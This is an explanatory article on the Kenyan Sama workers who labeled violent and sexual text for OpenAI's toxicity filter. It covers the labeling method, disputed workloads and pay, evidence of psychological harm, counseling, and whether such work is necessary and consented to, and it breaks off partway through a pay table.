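# Data workers' exposure to toxic content when labeling for AI safety

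## How toxic text was labeled for OpenAI in Kenya

Companies that offer chatbots also build programs that detect violent, sexual and hateful text. These programs learn from examples that people have read and labeled, and those people often work for a contractor far from the company's own offices. From November 2021 to March 2022, workers in Nairobi, Kenya, labeled passages about sexual abuse, violence and hatred for OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released ChatGPT in November 2022. They worked for Sama, another San Francisco company, which hires people in Kenya, Uganda and India to prepare data for technology firms. Perrigo (2023) made the project public in TIME magazine in January 2023. Some of the workers have since described lasting psychological harm, and four of them have petitioned Kenya's parliament.

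Reporters have used several job titles for the workers in Nairobi who labeled text for OpenAI. The workers call themselves content moderators, and much of the press does too, although their task for OpenAI was labeling. A content moderator decides whether a user's post stays on a platform. A company may later train AI on these decisions, but their immediate effect is on the post. A labeler assigns categories to texts or images, for example "hate speech" or "not hate speech". Each labeling decision becomes one of many thousands of examples used to train a toxicity filter, a program that detects violent, sexual, hateful or similar material, and removes nothing from any website. Labelers are one kind of data worker, a term for anyone who earns money by producing, labeling or checking the data on which companies train or test AI systems. Sama, an outsourcing firm, employed the Nairobi workers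 and sold their labor to OpenAI.

### How a toxicity filter is made

GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist output. By Perrigo's account, even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that dataset by hand. Facebook and other social media companies had already used labeled examples to train software to recognize hate speech, and OpenAI did the same. It also had a commercial motive. Journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a 2025 book on the company, said in the Scientific American interview *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that OpenAI wanted to put its models in front of millions of people and foresaw a public relations crisis if they produced racist abuse.

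In August 2022, OpenAI published *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes how the company built the filter it offered to customers. The models used are long out of date, but the paper is still the company's own account of the work in the period of the Sama contracts. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) thank "data workers" but name no outsourcing firm, so their figures describe the method, not what anyone in Nairobi read on a given day.

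Labelers followed OpenAI's written rules, which had five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three were graded by severity. For sexual content, the highest grade covered material involving minors, the next covered acts that could be illegal in real life, and the third covered other erotic content. A fourth grade, for medical or educational text, counted as acceptable. Hateful words were also acceptable if the writer quoted them in order to comment on them, but not if they expressed the writer's own view. Keywords alone couldn't settle these distinctions, so labelers had to read for who was involved, what happened and why the writer reported it. When outside labelers and OpenAI's internal auditors disagreed, the researchers reviewed the doubtful cases with them in regular sessions and rewrote the instructions with more examples.

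Markov and colleagues took passages for labeling from academic datasets, web pages in the public archive Common Crawl, and "production traffic", the text that passed through OpenAI's own services. They also had GPT-3 write some passages. Existing datasets held very little on self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so the researchers wrote a prompt template and filled it with random details, such as the type of narrator and the writing level. They used the resulting text to build a first filter and to train the labelers. Where a subcategory stayed scarce, they put known bad examples into the prompt and sent the new passages out for labeling. People still had to read the generated text because the filter got worse when the researchers added large amounts of it with automatic labels.

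Labelers then read each passage and assigned its categories, and auditors checked a sample. Harmless passages were so common that, in a random sample, a labeler could miss every rare case and still agree with the auditor nearly all the time. So for each category, the auditors took ten passages that labelers had marked as undesired and ten that the filter scored above 50 percent. The researchers also split the labeled data in two, trained a separate model on each half and had it score the other half. Auditors sampled the passages where the model and the labelers disagreed, and if more than 30 percent of the sample had errors, all the passages in dispute were labeled again.

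OpenAI used the labels to train a classifier, a small language model with eight outputs. There was one for each main category and one each for the worst grade of sexual, hateful and violent content. Each output is a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. A filter trained on public and synthetic examples scored 0.086 at detecting self-harm content, on a scale where 1 would mean finding every such passage with no false alarms. Adding 60,000 labeled passages from real production traffic raised the score to 0.621.

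The trained filter then helps to choose what people read next, a technique known as active learning. OpenAI used it because only 0.04 percent of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so labelers reading random text would spend nearly all their time on harmless passages. The company selected passages in three ways in parallel: at random, by taking those that the current filter scored as probably undesired, and by taking those with a score close to 0.5, where the filter was least able to separate undesired passages from acceptable ones.

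Markov and colleagues measured the effect of active learning in three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 production passages and picking about 2,000 for labeling. With random selection, 3.4 percent of the chosen passages received at least one undesired label, or roughly 70 in a batch of 2,000. With active learning, about 40 percent did, or roughly 800. The share of extremely graphic violence rose from 0.25 to 4.27 percent, and that of sexual content involving minors from 0.24 to 2.42 percent. Some of the passages that proved acceptable were selected only because the filter could not classify them, which made them slow to judge. Active learning gives the company a better filter for each label it pays for, but it also exposes labelers to far more disturbing and borderline text than ordinary traffic contains.

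A finished filter is mainly used to check what a user types and what the chatbot writes before the answer appears, and to remove toxic text from the data for future models. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the Kenyan labels contributed to both uses. TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* describes the Nairobi work as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a chatbot's answers and the company trains the chatbot on those ratings. This description is probably mistaken, because OpenAI spoke of a tool to detect toxic content, and Hao treats rating answers as a separate job that other workers did.

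### The work at Sama

Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project and spoke anonymously for fear of losing their livelihoods. The details of the contracts, billing and dates come from the documents, but the description of a normal workday comes mostly from the employees, and Sama disputes parts of it.

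OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labels on descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. In November 2021 it began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages. Sama divided around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. Most were "agents", the most junior labelers, and more senior quality analysts checked their labels. Later reports give a larger workforce, about 50 in the Wall Street Journal podcast *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), which was built on Hao's reporting from Nairobi, and 51 in the Guardian article *'It's destroyed me completely'* (Rowe, 2023). Nobody has explained the difference, which may depend on whether the count includes team leaders and people who joined or left during the project.

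*Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) lists the four workers who petitioned parliament in July 2023 as Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya. Several of them had come to the project from harmless work. Mathenge had labeled laser-scanner images for self-driving cars, and Mulinya's team had marked traffic signs and trees in street scenes. According to The Wall Street Journal, the workers did not know at first that OpenAI was the client, or where the passages came from. Mathenge told Rowe that his team sat in a secluded part of the office.

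The passages covered child sexual abuse, bestiality, incest, rape, murder, torture, suicide and self-harm. Much of the text seemed to come from the internet, and some of it from AI models. Hao gave the fullest account of the AI-generated text in an interview with Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*, saying that OpenAI prompted its models for many variations on horrific scenarios so that the labelers would see a wide range of examples. OpenAI's own paper describes the same practice, so the evidence for it does not depend on the workers' memory. Mathenge told TheWrap that his team could mark a text as child sexual abuse material, illegal, erotic or nonsexual, among other options. These four labels correspond closely to the four grades of sexual content in the published rules.

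A query that Perrigo found in the documents shows how hard it could be to choose a single label. In early March 2022, a Sama employee reading an explicit story about comic-book characters asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The story opens with a sexual assault, but the victim later appears to take part willingly. The log contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. The opening fits one category and the later part arguably fits another, but the passage had to be labeled as a whole. A labeler who stopped reading halfway would not have noticed the problem. OpenAI's researchers say they held their review sessions for cases like this, but it is unknown whether the Nairobi teams took part in any.

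Workers and Sama disagree about how much text a shift involved. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in nine hours. A Sama spokesperson put the number at 70. Okinyi later told Rowe that he would view up to 700 a day. The last column gives the average time per passage, assuming a nine-hour shift without breaks.

| Who gives the figure | Passages per shift | Minutes per passage |
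|---|---|---|
| Sama, to Perrigo | 70 | 7.7 |
| Three workers, to Perrigo (lower figure) | 150 | 3.6 |
| Three workers, to Perrigo (upper figure) | 250 | 2.2 |
| Okinyi, to Rowe | up to 700 | 0.8 |

Passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Labeling 250 passages of 1,000 words in one shift would require reading about 460 words a minute, roughly double the usual adult pace, with no time left to choose labels. The figure of 250 a shift is therefore plausible only if most passages were short or workers skimmed. Passages may well have been short for part of the project, since The Wall Street Journal reported that the first ones were no longer than two sentences and that later ones reached five or six paragraphs. A high count early on and a lower one towards the end would reconcile some of the numbers, but neither side said when its figure applied.

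Hendrix cites Hao's book for a quota of 15,000 items a month on the sexual content team, or nearly 700 per working day. That quota was Okinyi's own, so it does not independently confirm his figure. He was also a quality analyst, and checking other people's labels may be faster than assigning them from scratch. OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets. Sama's production logs, which would show the actual numbers, are not public.

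### The image pilot and the early end of the contracts

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI to collect sexual and violent images, some illegal under US law. The pilot appears to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI told Perrigo that labeling harmful images was a necessary step towards safer tools, but did not say what these images were for. According to a billing document, Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them, or about 56 cents each. The document sorts the images by OpenAI's internal codes, including C4 for child sexual abuse, C3, which includes rape, bestiality and sexual slavery, and V3 for graphic death, violence or serious injury.

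Sama and OpenAI disagree about how the pilot came to include illegal material. Sama said that its agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" about "some illegal categories" only after work had started. Sama said that its East African staff objected, and that it immediately stopped the pilot and gave notice that it would end all its other OpenAI projects. It also dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI called the matter a miscommunication, saying that it never intended anyone to collect C4 images and that it told Sama so as soon as it heard of the attempt.

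OpenAI first told Perrigo that the 1,400 images included C4 material, then said in a second statement that it could not confirm this because it had not opened the files. Its denial covers only C4, while Sama referred to illegal categories in the plural. The text of the additional instructions would show which company is right, but neither has released it.

Sama said it left because of the image request, but four employees told Perrigo that managers had blamed the end of the OpenAI contracts on TIME's investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published on February 14, 2022. The timing supports the managers' explanation, since Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues on February 17 that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". But the quoted message gives no reason, and the trouble over the images arose in the same few weeks, so both may have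 contributed.

Sama and OpenAI later gave other explanations. A Sama spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had a dispute with OpenAI over a related project, a description that fits the image pilot. Sama told Rowe that it had wanted to focus on computer vision, which meant labeling images for machines that recognize objects. OpenAI told TheWrap that it had asked Sama about working conditions and that Sama had then announced its exit from content moderation. A general move away from moderation explains little about February 2022, since Sama kept its Facebook moderation contract and did not announce until January 2023 that it would stop such work.

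In late February 2022, Sama's human resources staff called the OpenAI teams to a meeting and told them the company no longer wanted to expose them to such content. One labeler recalled that they replied that the work was how they provided for their families. Sama moved most of them to lower-paying projects, and others lost their jobs. Sama delivered the last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. OpenAI never paid the full $200,000, and put the value of the contracts at about $150,000.

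## What the exposure does to workers

Clinicians use several terms for the harm this work can do. One is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a formal psychiatric diagnosis. It requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by symptoms that last more than a month and cause distress or interfere with daily life. Typical symptoms are intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders of the event, persistent negative beliefs and constant alarm.

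Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering, as when a police analyst has nightmares about the victims in case files. It is not itself a diagnosis, but a severe case can meet the criteria for PTSD. Burnout is exhaustion and hopelessness that come from the demands of a job. A labeler who marks traffic signs against a quota can burn out without seeing anything disturbing, and one who reads abuse against a quota can have both conditions at once. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal et al., 2025) measured both with a standard questionnaire. One of its burnout items reads "I feel overwhelmed because my work load seems endless", and one of its secondary traumatic stress items is about feeling "on edge" because of helping others.

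### Exposure through a screen, and the case of invented abuse

The DSM-5 (2013), the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, accepts some indirect exposure to trauma as a cause of PTSD. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) quotes the criterion, which covers "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details of the traumatic event(s)". One of its examples is a police officer who repeatedly encounters details of child abuse. Exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures counts only if it is work-related, so a murder video can count for a moderator who watches it on shift but not for someone who watches it outside work.

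The DSM-5's exposure criterion for PTSD is harder to apply when the abuse a labeler reads is fictional or machine-written. The Nairobi teams read some of both. The criterion refers to "the traumatic event(s)", and its examples, child abuse cases and human remains, involve real people. Read literally, it rules out PTSD for someone who has read only invented abuse, however severe the symptoms. A clinician would have to choose another diagnosis, such as adjustment disorder, which the DSM-5 provides for PTSD-like symptoms after an event that does not meet the criterion.

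Most labelers have probably read some true accounts. Much of the Nairobi text apparently came from the internet, where true and invented accounts look alike. After months of such reading, a labeler would probably have seen enough real cases to meet the criterion. Proving this for a particular labeler would require the passages that person read.

People can have a stress reaction to harming a victim they know is invented. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that repeated Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience with a virtual learner. Participants had to give her increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory task. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, but it remained above the baseline. However, the participants were inflicting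 harm, not just reading about it, and the researchers measured their stress during the experiment, so the result cannot establish that months of reading cause lasting illness.

### Accounts and studies of labelers

The most direct evidence comes from four people who labeled text for OpenAI, all of whom told Perrigo that the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after he read a graphic description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a young child. "That was torture," he said, and he told Perrigo that a week of such passages left him disturbed by Friday. His visions closely resemble the intrusive memories of secondary traumatic stress. But these were four of about three dozen labelers, and Perrigo reported no medical examination of them, so their accounts cannot establish how many of their colleagues were affected or how badly.

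There is still little research on labelers as a group. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2026) draws on questionnaires from 81 African data workers and reports psychological stress alongside short contracts and economic instability. The African Content Moderators Union co-produced the study, and two of the Nairobi petitioners, Mathenge and Okinyi, helped write it. The questions drew on union members' experience and served the union's organizing goals. The study is therefore better at documenting complaints than at estimating how common illness is. Economic insecurity could also account for some of the stress.

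Clients rarely collect better figures on harm to workers. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 people who design labeling and testing tasks for crowdworkers, freelancers who take short paid jobs online. The designers often inferred harm from indirect signals after a task was over. A freelancer who felt ill and stopped taking such tasks might leave no trace in the designers' records.

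People who label hate speech may face a further risk if they belong to the group it attacks. In a research workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), four queer participants examined a scenario about labeling toxic content. They expected queer labelers to face concentrated exposure to hatred of people like themselves, and pointed out that labelers in hostile countries could not safely explain their distress. This hypothesis is plausible, but it comes from a half-hour exercise that did not measure anyone's health.

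### The Nairobi diagnoses

The largest set of medical findings concerns people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, in the same city but on a different project. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with PTSD and other conditions. Their lawyers filed his reports in court on December 4, 2024, as Stockwell reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024). Kenyans.co.ke's *Over 140 Kenyan Facebook Moderators Diagnosed With Severe PTSD* reports that he diagnosed 144 of the 185 people in the lawsuit, and that 81 percent of the 144, or about 117, had severe PTSD. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* also lists generalized anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder, but it describes the whole group's PTSD as severe, which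 contradicts the 81 percent figure.

Kanyanya reported that the moderators watched videos of murders, suicides, sexual violence and child abuse every day. In an affidavit excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an organization that tracks companies' human rights records, he wrote that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped. Lasting trauma could explain this, but so could the loss of their jobs and the strain of a long lawsuit.

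A specialist's examination is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but one side in a court case used these reports, and there was no comparison group, such as Sama employees who had labeled only harmless images. People who felt well also had less reason to sue, though the size of the group limits how much this can explain. Perrigo reports that Sama's exit from Facebook moderation eliminated about 200 jobs in Nairobi, so the 185 claimants may have been most of the final workforce, although some could have left earlier. The diagnoses are strong evidence that many moderators in this office were ill, but weaker evidence of how much of the illness the content caused.

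Doctors have also diagnosed PTSD in a moderator outside the Kenyan lawsuit. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) describe the moderator, a patient at a hospital in Barcelona, and suggest that the condition could be an example of secondary trauma.

### Surveys and interviews of moderators

Surveys conducted outside of lawsuits find lower rates of illness. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 moderators at an international entertainment company, about 80 percent of its moderation staff. On a ten-question scale of psychological distress, 24 percent scored in the moderate to severe range, and 34 percent reached a score associated with clinical depression. The average score was 10.7 out of 40, compared with 4.7 in a sample of the general population.

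The 29 percent of moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on that scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also scored nearly 9 points higher on a secondary trauma scale that runs from 17 to 85. Moderators with weekly or monthly exposure scored about the same as those with less, so only daily exposure was associated with higher scores. However, the moderators decided for themselves which content was distressing, and those who were already struggling may have counted more of it.

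An earlier survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues found moderate to severe distress in 34.6 percent of moderators. It was anonymous and online, and traumatized people may have been more willing to answer. The lower rate in the later survey, which reached most of one company's staff, is consistent with that possibility, although its respondents were also younger and more often in Asia. Other researchers report very different results from what appears to be the earlier survey. Pendse and colleagues, for example, give 93.1 percent of 188 moderators. Spence and DeMarco's own figures are safer to use.

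Gauthier and colleagues studied PTSD specifically. They gave questionnaires to 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. In the Seattle area, they also gave clinical interviews to 19 moderators and to a comparison group of 26 labelers and technical support workers, who did not expect to see distressing material.

| Group | Probable PTSD, questionnaire | PTSD, interview | Probable depression, questionnaire | Current mood disorder, interview |
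|---|---|---|---|---|
| International moderators (166) | 25.9% | no interviews | 48.5% | no interviews |
| US moderators (19) | 26.3% | 5.3% | 42.1% | 15.8% |
| US labelers and support workers (26) | 15.4% | 0% | 30.8% | 0% |

Five of the 19 US moderators passed the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but interviewers found the disorder in only one. Such questionnaires screen for people who may need an examination. The international figure of 26 percent could therefore also fall sharply if clinicians interviewed everyone, though 19 people are too few to estimate by how much.

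Interviewers rated the severity of PTSD symptoms on a scale that goes up to 80, and the US moderators averaged 5.6 while the comparison group averaged 0.04. Much of this gap may come from the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one, but only one of the 26 comparison workers did, and the other 25 appear to have been counted as zeros. This problem does not affect the difference in mood disorders, but that difference had disappeared three months later. None of these surveys assessed people before they started moderating, so earlier illness may explain part of the results.

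### People who provoke AI into harmful output

Red-teamers test AI models by trying to make them produce harmful output. Like the labelers of synthetic passages, they read abuse that they know a machine wrote. Pendse and colleagues list guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and symptoms of PTSD among red-teamers, drawing on press accounts and interviews by other researchers. They argue for better protection and present no new measurements. They also cite a contrary result from the AI company Anthropic, whose red-teamers felt positively about their tasks.

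According to Pendse and colleagues, part of the harm to red-teamers comes from the roles they play. A red-teamer may have to write as a white supremacist would, for instance, and can afterwards feel guilt or shame at having acted against their own values, known as moral injury. This evidence does not apply to labelers, who read and classify text without playing its author. Red-teamers' nightmares and intrusive thoughts are more relevant to labelers, since they suggest that abuse can disturb a reader who knows that no real person suffered.

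### How far the evidence applies to text labelers

Most of the measurements come from moderators, who see images and videos as well as text. The experiment with the virtual learner suggests that text alone has a weaker effect, but readers also picture what they read. The labeler with recurring visions had seen no image of the scene, and told Perrigo he was disturbed "from thinking through that picture". In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators more prone to mental imagery had more severe PTSD symptoms, although the smaller US sample did not confirm this.

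Labeling may be worse for workers than moderation because they spend more time with the material. Spence and DeMarco write that moderators often have to decide within about 10 to 30 seconds. Most estimates of the Nairobi workload imply two minutes or more per passage, and labelers had to pay close attention to who did what to whom. The moderators Gauthier and colleagues studied spent an average of 3 hours a day on distressing content in the international sample and 4.7 in the American one. If only half the passages in a nine-hour Nairobi shift were disturbing, a labeler would have spent about 4.5 hours on them. But the OpenAI project lasted about five months, while Spence and DeMarco's moderators had been in their jobs for an average of 21 months.

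The way studies find participants also distorts the rates. Workplace surveys may understate the harm because they miss people who left because they were ill. A lawsuit probably overstates it because it attracts people who believe they were harmed. Even going by the lower survey figures, full-time labeling of violent and sexual text would probably leave a substantial minority of workers with serious distress. How many would develop PTSD is unknown, because no one has published clinical interviews with a representative group of text labelers.

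### The dispute over counseling

Sama's OpenAI labelers were entitled to see "wellness" counselors. All four who spoke to Perrigo said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said management repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called it "incorrect" that workers had only group sessions, and said they could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time.

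OpenAI said Sama was responsible for providing mental health support. Its "previous understanding" had been that Sama offered individual counseling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content and let them decline any task without penalty. OpenAI did not tell Perrigo what the limit was or whether it had checked that Sama kept to it.

Sama and the workers contradict each other on individual sessions, but both could be right about general access, because therapists may have been available at hours when labelers felt unable to stop work. A labeler who spent an hour with a counselor would have had to catch up on about 28 passages at the workers' highest figure of 250 a shift, or about 8 at Sama's figure of 70. Appointment records and production logs would help settle the matter.

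Better access might not have helped much, because the evidence for counseling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. The earlier survey had found no benefit on any of these measures. People in distress may be more likely to seek counseling, which would hide some of its effect. Forty percent of the moderators in the later survey thought the service had improved their mental health, and 61 percent said it made them feel heard or valued. Nearly a third were at least somewhat worried about confidentiality, and these moderators reported more distress. Such worries could also matter at Sama, where the employer provided the service.

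Savio and colleagues followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing firm TaskUs, which gave them paid time during shifts for a resilience program. Attendance was 80 to 90 percent. On a scale from 10 to 50, average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout rose by about one point. Both averages stayed in the questionnaire's low range.

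These results are better than one would expect from the Nairobi diagnoses, but they do not show that the program worked. All the researchers were TaskUs employees, the company had screened applicants for psychological resilience, and there was no control group. Moderators were first surveyed about two months into the job on average, too late to capture any early harm. Only 131 people completed the third survey, and they had started with slightly lower stress scores than the full group. Some of the others had joined too recently to take part, but the worst-affected moderators may also have left.

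## Whether the work is necessary, informed and fairly paid

OpenAI and Sama never published a full defense of the Nairobi project, but their statements to reporters imply one with three premises: people must read toxic material to build filters, the workers know what they will see and can refuse it, and the pay compensates them for it. The defense fails if any of these is false. For example, even if someone has to read descriptions of abuse, it may be wrong to give the job to a person who cannot afford to turn it down.

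### Do filters need human readers?

When OpenAI hired Sama, it had good reason to call the labeling necessary, because its self-harm filter worked poorly without labeled passages from real traffic. Developers have since built models that can classify text from written rules. Given a policy and a passage, the model reasons about how the rules apply and returns a label. If the policy changes, nobody has to label new training examples.

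OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests two such models. Both scored 82.9 percent on the test passages OpenAI released with its 2022 paper. The score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of undesired passages the model finds. In a harder internal test, which required applying several policies at once, the larger model got every label right for 46.3 percent of the texts. OpenAI acknowledges that filters trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled samples can still do better. Reasoning models are also too slow and expensive to run on everything, so the company uses smaller classifiers to choose what its own reasoning model examines.

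Rule-following models can also catch more violations than a system already in use. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave general-purpose models the rules of the social network Bluesky and had them judge 4,000 real posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 27 broke the rules. The best model, Gemini 3.5, found about 18 of these and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. Bluesky's own combination of software and human moderators found about 3, with no false alarms.

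To score the models, however, two of the researchers had to look through all 4,000 posts, about 1,200 of which were harmful, and a third settled their disagreements. Where two models gave different answers, people also had to judge which had decided better. When two researchers did this, their agreement was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

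Software can also write some of the rules. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts a moderation policy from a short human-written description. In several subject areas, its rules worked about as well as those written by experts. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that needs no training and relies on a library of past decisions, but its performance depends on how accurate, complete and recent those decisions are.

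People still have to read harmful material to test filters, label new kinds of abuse that existing rules and cases do not cover, and settle disputed cases. They may need to read thousands of passages rather than the tens of thousands that OpenAI sent to Sama. But if machines label the easy passages, those left for people will be more ambiguous and possibly more disturbing.

Anthropologist Mary L. Gray and computer scientist Siddharth Suri described a similar pattern in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. They studied people in the United States and India who did short online jobs behind services that looked automatic. Gray and Suri argued that each advance in automation creates new tasks that only people can do, which they called the paradox of automation's last mile, and that this is a reason to protect such workers better. Red-teaming fits their argument, since demand for it grew with chatbots.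 In the 2024 essay *AI Red-Teaming Is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*, Tarleton Gillespie, Ryland Shaw, Gray and Jina Suh called for research into who does this work, under what labor arrangements and with what psychological harm. They wanted AI companies to avoid repeating the mistakes of content moderation.

### Can software soften what people see?

Software might make the material less distressing for people who must look at it. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested six ways of showing disturbing images to crowdworkers. Those who could adjust the blur with a slider reported more positive feelings than those who saw unblurred images, but a fixed blur brought no such benefit. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring reduced negative feelings by 26 percent on average but made the images much harder to interpret.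 In two other experiments, with 309 and 365 mock moderators, neither blurring nor grayscale reduced any of the negative effects measured. The benefit may therefore depend on the type of blur and how much control the viewer has.

Blurring does little for text, because the distress comes from what the words mean. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting instead, asking 80 participants to moderate 100 hateful comments for a fictional news site. One group saw the original comments. The others saw versions that hid who was being targeted, softened the offensive phrases or did both, and could click to see the original words. Accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group, but participants who saw altered comments reported no less fatigue or negative emotion than those who saw the originals, though in interviews they described the tool as an emotional buffer.

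Participants who saw altered comments also rated the hatred as less severe. That would be a serious problem in work like the Nairobi project if labelers had to grade severity, as OpenAI's published rules required. A labeler could click to see the original before grading it, but would then lose much of the protection.

The claim that people must read toxic text to build filters was thus well supported in 2021, but is much weaker for bulk labeling in 2026. Even in 2021, it did not justify having the same few people read that text for whole shifts. Four times as many labelers, each spending a quarter of their time on it, could have produced the same labels. Spence and DeMarco's survey found higher distress only among moderators with daily exposure, which suggests that rotating people between projects might have helped.

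### Do workers know what they will see, and can they refuse?

Sama's labelers probably knew in general terms what they were reading, since Sama paid them a monthly bonus for explicit content. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty. But Perrigo reports a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70, which workers lost if they moved to other projects. A labeler who opted out would therefore probably have given up about 29 percent of the combined amount, even if Sama imposed no formal penalty.

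Two studies examine how people who commission such tasks warn crowdworkers, who choose each task separately and should find it easier to refuse one than an office employee would. For *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues interviewed task designers about a task they had created and what they had told workers about it. The designers had no shared standard for warnings. One named hate speech and explained why it could be distressing, another gave only a general notice that there might be sensitive material, and a third considered an accurate task description sufficient. One assumed that crowdworkers already knew what the internet was like.

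Some designers thought warnings improved the data because prepared workers paid more attention. Others feared warnings would scare people away or influence their answers. One designer chose not to restrict a task to workers who had agreed to see sensitive content, because the study needed people who would react to it. Some companies had written guidelines, but a designer at one of them said there "would be no consequences" for failing to warn workers. Another designer told workers they could leave at any time, but anyone who left early lost the payment.

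In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) looked for better ways to warn workers about content. They held separate one-hour sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform employees, so that workers could speak freely. Participants described their own experiences and an ideal warning, then criticized and changed mock-ups that ranged from a vague notice to filters for particular kinds of content. Workers generally wanted specific warnings, but some feared that filters would leave them with too few jobs. One worker had finished a task despite growing distress because there was no way to skip the worst parts. Another learned only by watching a violent scene that they never wanted to see people injured again.

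That last experience shows a limit of informed consent, since even an accurate warning cannot tell people how they will react. Workers can also get used to the material and stop noticing its effect on them. They therefore have to be able to withdraw consent during the work. Qian and colleagues report that both workers and some designers favored partial payment for those who stop. A platform executive suggested letting workers choose between one harmful question and several harmless ones for the same pay. Workers could then realistically refuse harmful questions, if the platform had enough harmless work to offer. The study is too small to show how common these preferences are, and all its participants lived in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

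Sociologist and computer scientist Milagros Miceli has studied why data workers seldom challenge what clients ask of them. In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Julian Posada examined an outsourcing firm in Argentina and three platforms used by workers in Venezuela. They analyzed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. The instructions presented the client's view of the world as the correct way to interpret the data, and interfaces and performance scores left workers little room to interpret it differently. Workers who depended on the income had strong reasons to obey. By this account, a labeler may have a formal right to question or decline a task but need the income too much to risk using that right.

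Miceli later helped set up the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024. Fifteen data workers from several countries, including Kenya and Venezuela, investigated their own workplaces as community researchers. The project adapted a questionnaire Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880, but participants chose their own questions and presented their findings as essays, films, podcasts and other works. One participant, the former moderator Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, documented mental illness and drug dependency among African moderators. Workers may tell a colleague things they would hide from a manager or an outside academic. The method is less suited to estimating how common a problem is, because the participants did not interview random samples.

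Fear may also have discouraged workers at Sama from refusing work. Fairwork, a research project that rates companies' labor standards, found "a broader culture of fear" at the company, according to Pidoux and colleagues. Fairwork also acknowledged that Sama's management had engaged with its findings and promised improvements. No published record shows how many of OpenAI's labelers asked to skip a passage or leave the project, or what happened to them if they did. The available evidence suggests that the labelers had some knowledge of the material but little ability to refuse it.

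### Does the pay compensate?

Perrigo calculated take-home pay from payslips and interviews, while Sama gave him a higher range.

| Hourly amount | US dollars |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | 12.50 |
| Agents' take-home pay, according to Perrigo | 1.32 to 1.44 |
| Quality analysts' take-home pay, according to Perrigo | up to 2.00 |
| Workers' take-home pay, according to Sama | 1.46 to 3.74 |
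| Minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist | 1.52 |

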